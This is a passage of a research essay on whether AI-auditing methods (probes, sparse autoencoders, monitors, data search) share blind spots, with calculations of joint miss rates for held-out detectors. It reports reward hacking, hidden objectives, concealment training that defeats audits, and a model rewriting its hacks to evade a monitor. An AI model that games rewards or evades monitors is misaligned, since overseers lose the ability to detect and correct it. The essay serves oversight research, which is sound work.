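*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a contest between human teams that gives a more favourable picture of interpretability. The researchers first taught a model about errors in the scoring systems used to train language models, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that its training hadn't rewarded. Four teams who knew nothing about this looked for anything worrying, and three found the hidden objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

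AI agents later repeated the contest, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning it. But black-box tools performed best across AuditBench's 56 models. This difference provides little evidence about whether the methods miss the same traits, but it shows that a method's rank depends on the test model. Activation-based tools don't use the training data, so searching it might reveal a trait that leaves little trace in activations. Anthropic has since rebuilt the contest's model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data, so other researchers can try their methods on it.

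*Pando* (2026) tests how much a white-box method adds to what an AI agent can learn from a model's answers. The agent sees ten questions and the model's answers, with or without one interpretability method's output for those questions, and then predicts the model's decisions on new inputs. Some models explain their decisions truthfully, some misleadingly and some not at all. When the explanations were truthful, the agent did at least as well without any white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, methods that trace how strongly each part of the input affects the answer were useful, but most others failed. A baseline with the same questions also matters for measuring dependence between two tools, because it separates what the tools reveal from what any reader could learn from the transcript.

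*AxBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with methods trained on labelled examples at detecting ordinary concepts. A language model wrote the examples from concept descriptions, many of which came from the autoencoders' own lists. Even so, simple baselines outperformed the autoencoders. The labels may have favoured the trained methods, since their training examples and the test used the same kind of synthetic data. For a final audit, the ranking matters less than whether the autoencoder detects any cases that the better method misses, which the average scores in *AxBench* don't show.

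### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined shared weaknesses by argument instead of measurement. They listed seven conditions that might defeat a safety technique: the technique costs too much, AI abilities advance very far or very suddenly, models become deceptive early in training, AI systems collude, training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly, judging an answer is no easier than producing it, or a model draws dangerous lessons from its safety training. They then asked which of these threaten each of seven techniques.

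| Technique | Conditions that may defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training on people's ratings of answers | 5 | 0 |
| Training on an AI's ratings | 6 | 0 |
| Having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
| Having two AI systems debate before a judge | 5 | 1 |
| Finding and altering concepts in a model's activations | 2 | 0 |
| Building an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act | 1 | 2 |
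| Building up a model's skills from tasks that a person splits into parts | 2 | 0 |

The first three techniques fail under nearly the same conditions because they all adjust a finished language model using judgements of its answers. Six of the seven techniques depend on the model generalizing correctly from its training. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on the first three alone is risky, and that debate and the activation-based technique would work well together because each makes up for most of the other's weaknesses.

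Dung and Mai's table records whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often the condition occurs or how likely the technique is to fail under it. A shared condition is more like a shared fault than a coincident failure. Four of Knight and Leveson's programs shared the cosine fault, but it rarely made them fail together. Two techniques could likewise share most of their conditions and still fail at different times. The classification is also uncertain in places. The table lists deception as no threat to the last technique, but Dung and Mai write in the discussion that it may be one. They call the analysis exploratory and expect evidence to change it.

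Only one row of the table concerns interpretability, so the table can't show whether two interpretability methods fail together. For that row, Dung and Mai argue that an interpretability technique may fail if dangerous behaviour has no stable representation inside the model, or if the model has learned to deceive before anyone applies the technique. Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders all depend on finding the behaviour in the activations, so the lack of a stable representation could make all three fail together.

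## What shared misses do to a held-out audit

An auditor who saves an interpretability method for the end of training expects it to catch problems that earlier checks missed. The more its misses overlap with those of the earlier checks, the less it adds.

### Who wants to hold methods back

People who object to training on a model's internals usually want to protect a later audit. In the comments under Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, one reader calls the held-out detector the "core load bearing idea". Developers who train on a model's behaviour can still check its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and then its activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they may only have taught the model to hide it from that check.

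*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes collecting many imperfect measures of good behaviour, training on some and keeping the rest for evaluation. It explicitly assumes that the measures are "diverse and relatively uncorrelated". A held-out measure is therefore less useful the more its failures correlate with those of the measures used in training. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), by a researcher at the safety group Aether, sets a similar requirement and distinguishes two kinds of correlation. Training against one check may make both worse, or the two may have shared blind spots from the start. Aether is still studying how correlated different monitors are.

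Anthropic already follows part of this plan. Its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview describes an "outer layer" of oversight (monitoring during training, audits, and monitoring in use) that it treats as a test set. When this layer exposes a problem, staff build a simple separate test that reproduces it, try fixes against that test, and take the training data for the fix from a source separate from both. The separation isn't complete. Findings from the outer layer still influence training indirectly, and a technical error let the software that scores the model read its chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

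Interpretability has played a smaller part in this so far. For its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic experimented with activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features inside a model influence its output. In an audit of the same model, it also used a method that translates activations into text, and corroborated the findings with what it called "independent methods". Corroboration guards against false alarms but does little about misses, because researchers look for confirmation only after one method has found something.

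The April update also bases its view of the training process on "several independent lines of evidence". One is that the worst kinds of misalignment would leave signs in the training data, where monitors would probably find them. Another is that similar training didn't tend to make earlier models coherently misaligned. But the developers presumably judged those models partly by similar monitoring, so a trait that the monitors can't detect would weaken both lines.

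*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes the same dependence in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which breaks the risk down into products of probabilities. Many of the report's arguments that a probability is low rely on the absence of observed misalignment and on the assumption that models are unlikely to be able to hide it. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if the assessor estimates each one given that the earlier events have happened. According to the paper, Anthropic does this in at least one place, where it is less confident of limiting the harm from pervasive misalignment that its checks have missed than from kinds it already knows about.

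### Two methods that each miss one bad model in five

Suppose methods A and B each miss 20% of bad models. Models reach the final audit only after A has reported them clean, and B is the held-out method. If the two methods' misses are independent, B catches 80% of the bad models that A cleared, the same share it catches of all bad models.

If φ, the correlation between their misses, is 0.5, the formula for the joint miss rate gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, so 12% of bad models get past both methods. A alone misses 20%, so B catches only 8 of every 20 bad models that A clears, or 40%. In general, if each method misses a share p of bad models, B catches (1 − p)(1 − φ) of the ones that A cleared.

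Shared misses raise the chance that a model is bad after B has also found nothing. Suppose 10% of the models that reach B are bad, and B wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Of 1,000 models that reach B, 900 are sound, and B clears 855 of them. If the misses are independent, B also clears 20 of the 100 bad models, so 20 of the 875 cleared models, or 2.3%, are bad. If the misses have a φ of 0.5, B clears 60 bad models, so 60 of the 915 cleared models, or 6.6%, are bad.

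| φ | Bad models that B catches, of those A cleared | Chance that the model is bad after B clears it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0 | 80% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 10.5% |

The first row shows the lowest correlation possible at these miss rates. In the last row, a clean result from B makes it slightly more likely that the model is bad, because B flags some sound models and none of the bad ones.

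φ was about 0.25 for two people reading code for faults and averaged 0.4 to 0.56 for panels of leading AI judges. Published comparisons of interpretability methods mostly give average success rates, which aren't enough to calculate φ.

### Why the models that remain are harder

Two methods' misses can have a correlation of 0.5 even if the methods don't resemble each other. Suppose two-thirds of bad models are easy, so both methods always catch them, and each method independently misses 60% of the hard third. Each then misses 20% of all bad models, and φ is exactly 0.5. Every bad model that A clears is a hard one, so B catches 40% of them. An auditor who tested B on a representative sample of bad models would correctly measure an 80% catch rate, but would be wrong to apply it to the bad models that A clears.

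A second search of a program for faults has the same problem. A third audit method with the same weakness would again catch only 40% of the bad models that the earlier methods missed. Together the three would miss 7.2% of bad models, nine times the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent.

Shared misses can greatly reduce the benefit of combining methods even when the correlation between pairs is low. Suppose 5% of bad models escape every method, and the methods miss the others independently, with each method missing 20% of all bad models. The correlation between any two methods' misses is then only 0.21, but three methods together miss 5.4% of bad models, and adding more methods cannot bring that below 5%.

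Selection also matters in retraining. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* recommends discarding a model that fails the final test and training another by a different recipe. One commenter expected the recipes to succeed or fail together, because many would work if alignment is easy and almost none would if it is hard. In the extreme version, using MacDermott's numbers, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none does, and the test is right 90% of the time. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the chance is 10%, and on the third, 1.2%. A developer who keeps going until some model passes will end up with an aligned one 10% of the time, the same as with no test. A reply to the comment said that some recipes would probably fail even if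 alignment were easy, so testing would still help.

Training against a detector can be worse than filtering with it, because the model may learn to evade detection while keeping the trait the detector targets. This happened with the fixed probe in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*.

### Could different principles do better than independence?

Two methods can do better together than they would if their misses were independent. If B were strongest where A is weakest, it would catch more than 80% of the models that A cleared. A code reader and a tester together did better than independence predicts on one of the railway programs. Interpretability methods differ enough to make a similar result conceivable. A probe needs labelled examples of the trait, a sparse autoencoder doesn't, and a search of the training data doesn't use activations.

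*How to train your model organism* offers some support. An auditing agent tried to recover the bias planted in each of 163 clinical models, using ordinary conversation and tools such as honesty steering and the Jacobian lens. Each tool request used up two turns. Which tools helped depended on the bias. All three white-box methods helped with models that had a bias about race, but steering lowered recovery by 0.21 on models that had a bias about age. How hard a model is to audit therefore varies from method to method, as Littlewood and Miller's theory requires for a useful pair of methods.

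But this advantage is easy to lose. Suppose A and B each still miss 20% of bad models, but both miss the same model only when neither can detect it. If such models make up more than 4% of bad models, the pair does worse than two independent methods would. For three methods that each miss 20%, the limit is 0.8%. Differences between methods can't compensate for bad models that none of them can detect, and the evidence suggests two ways such models could arise.

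One source of shared misses is training a model to hide. The concealment training in AuditBench (Sheshadri et al.) targeted black-box attacks, which try to extract a confession through conversation. White-box methods should have held up better if they worked on different principles. A commenter on the benchmark's announcement had expected this and was surprised that white-box methods lost as much effectiveness as black-box ones. This is evidence against the hope that methods can fail together less often than independent ones would, but it isn't decisive, because the same AI investigator interpreted every tool's output and may account for part of the shared loss.

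Ordinary training can also weaken several held-out methods at once. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* describes an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which a model learning to write Python functions could see the test that would score them, and began writing the expected answers directly into its code. Scores for several deception probes trained on examples from other settings fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, even when the model was not trained against a probe. The model had come to treat the cheating as acceptable, so it no longer looked like deception internally. A new probe trained on examples of this cheating detected it perfectly, but an auditor could build that probe only after learning what to look for.

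That experiment tested only probes, so it doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle would have failed with them. The post argues that probes are easier to hold out than chain-of-thought monitors, since developers can train new ones on different data and at different layers, but adds that their correlation needs more study. On present evidence, it makes sense to hold back methods of different kinds, but not to assume that their misses will be uncorrelated, let alone negatively correlated.

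### What measuring the overlap would take

Software engineers have faced the same measurement problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions that vote. The probability that any particular pair fails together can't exceed the system's failure probability. An assessor who wants to show that the system fails less than once in a billion hours must therefore show, directly or indirectly, that each pair fails together less often than that. The assessor can't infer this from the versions' separate failure rates without an assumption about how often their failures overlap.

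In one example, each version fails on one input in a million and runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

Testing for joint failures doesn't justify the calculation, because finding none is weak evidence of independence, just as a clean service record is. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are 1,000 times as common as independence predicts, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not show one. They concluded that experiments can disprove an assumption about overlap but can never confirm it at the reliability that aircraft require.

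An audit doesn't need to establish a miss rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion, so its measurements would take hundreds of cases rather than centuries of testing. If a set of methods produces no joint misses on n model organisms, the auditor can be 95% confident that the joint miss rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one joint miss more than 95% of the time.

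| Methods, each missing 20% | Joint miss rate if independent | Organisms needed, with no joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 75 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 375 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1,875 |
| 5 | 0.032% | 9,375 |

Each additional method makes the claim five times stronger on paper, but supporting it takes five times as many organisms. The numbers in the last column are minimums. If three methods jointly miss 0.8% of bad models, the auditor has only a 5% chance of testing 375 organisms without a joint miss. For an 80% chance of supporting the weaker claim that the joint rate is below 2%, the auditor would need about 600 organisms and could allow up to six joint misses.

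Existing collections are smaller. With no joint misses, the 163 clinical models would put the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate at about 1.8%, and only for biases in clinical reasoning. AuditBench's 56 models would put it at about 5% if they counted as separate cases. But they share 14 behaviours, and if methods tend to miss all four models with the same behaviour, the evidence is closer to 14 cases. The bound would then be 19%, barely better than a single method that misses 20%. In a test from January 2026, a human working with an auditing agent at Anthropic caught all three models that overtly sabotaged their work and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With three cases, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 63%.

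A rougher question takes fewer organisms to answer. To find out whether B catches 80% or 40% of the bad models that A clears, an auditor needs about 20 organisms that A has missed, which means testing A on about 100. If B catches 13 or more of the 20, the result points to 80%, and if it catches fewer, to 40%. If one of those figures is true, the chance of choosing the wrong one is only 2% to 3%. This test could expose a badly chosen pair of methods long before anyone could support a joint miss rate of 0.8%.

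### Do model organisms resemble the real case?

Butler and Finelli could assume that their test inputs came from real operating conditions, but an auditor can't make the equivalent assumption because nobody knows what kinds of bad models ordinary training produces.

Some organisms are probably too easy to catch, because narrow training leaves a trace that several methods can detect. If so, the methods will jointly miss organisms less often than real bad models.

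Organisms can also be too hard. Anthropic tested its training monitor on examples of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. The monitor detected about 90% of the hacks often enough that Anthropic would have rated them a severe issue in training. All the detectable examples stayed above that threshold after a model rewrote them once to make them less conspicuous. About 40% fell below it when the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds. Anthropic considers this last test unrealistic because it doesn't train against the monitor. The measured miss rate depends heavily on how determined researchers assume a model to be.

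Claude Mythos Preview is a real case in which several checks fell short together. Anthropic wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first decided to use the model internally. The most concerning early behaviour appeared during complex internal use, not in the evaluations, and monitoring of the model's training had shown only loosely similar reward hacking. According to the April update, the main remaining danger will probably come from rare actions in situations that happen to offer good opportunities. Auditors in AuditBench also had the most trouble with behaviours that depend on the situation.

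Suppose one real bad model in ten is of a kind that no organism represents, and all the methods miss that kind. Even if the auditor measures a joint miss rate of 0.8% on organisms, the joint miss rate on real bad models is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or 10.7%. Adding more organisms of the kinds already represented would hardly change the second rate.

### What an auditor can claim without independence

A set of methods misses no more bad models than its best member does, however much their misses overlap, because a model that escapes all of them must escape that one. If A and B each miss 20%, together they miss between 0% and 20%. Using this bound requires a good estimate of the best method's miss rate. A method that missed 20 of 100 organisms could have a true miss rate as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. If an auditor uses the same organisms to choose the best of several methods and to measure its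 miss rate, the measured rate will tend to be too low.

This bound holds only if each method is applied separately and an alarm from any one of them counts as a detection. It doesn't hold if one investigator receives all the tools at once, because a tool can mislead the investigator, as steering apparently did with the age bias.

The bound also covers all bad models, not just those A has cleared. Among the bad models A has cleared, B's miss rate can be as high as its overall miss rate divided by A's. If both miss 20% of bad models, that limit is 100%, so a clean result from B guarantees nothing beyond what A has already established. If B misses only 5%, it misses at most a quarter of the bad models A cleared. With the earlier 10% chance of a bad model and 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result from B then lowers that chance to at most 2.8%, however much the misses overlap. Developers who expect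 training against a method to spoil it therefore have a reason to hold back their most reliable one.

Methods with opposite strengths can support a tighter bound. Suppose A misses 5% of models that acquired their trait from documents and 35% of those that acquired it from demonstrations, and B does the reverse. If the two kinds are equally common, each method misses 20% overall. But the better method for each kind misses 5% of it, so the pair misses at most 5%, whatever the mixture of kinds or the overlap between their misses. Supporting that bound would take at least 60 models of each kind, with no misses by the method that is better at that kind. The AuditBench tools don't offer such a pair, since they generally did worse on the models trained from demonstrations.

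If an alarm from any one method is enough to reject a model, the share of sound models rejected can't exceed the sum of the methods' false-alarm rates. Five methods that each wrongly flag 5% of sound models will together reject between 5% and 25% of them. Overlap in false alarms helps the developer, because methods that wrongly flag the same sound models reject fewer of them in total.
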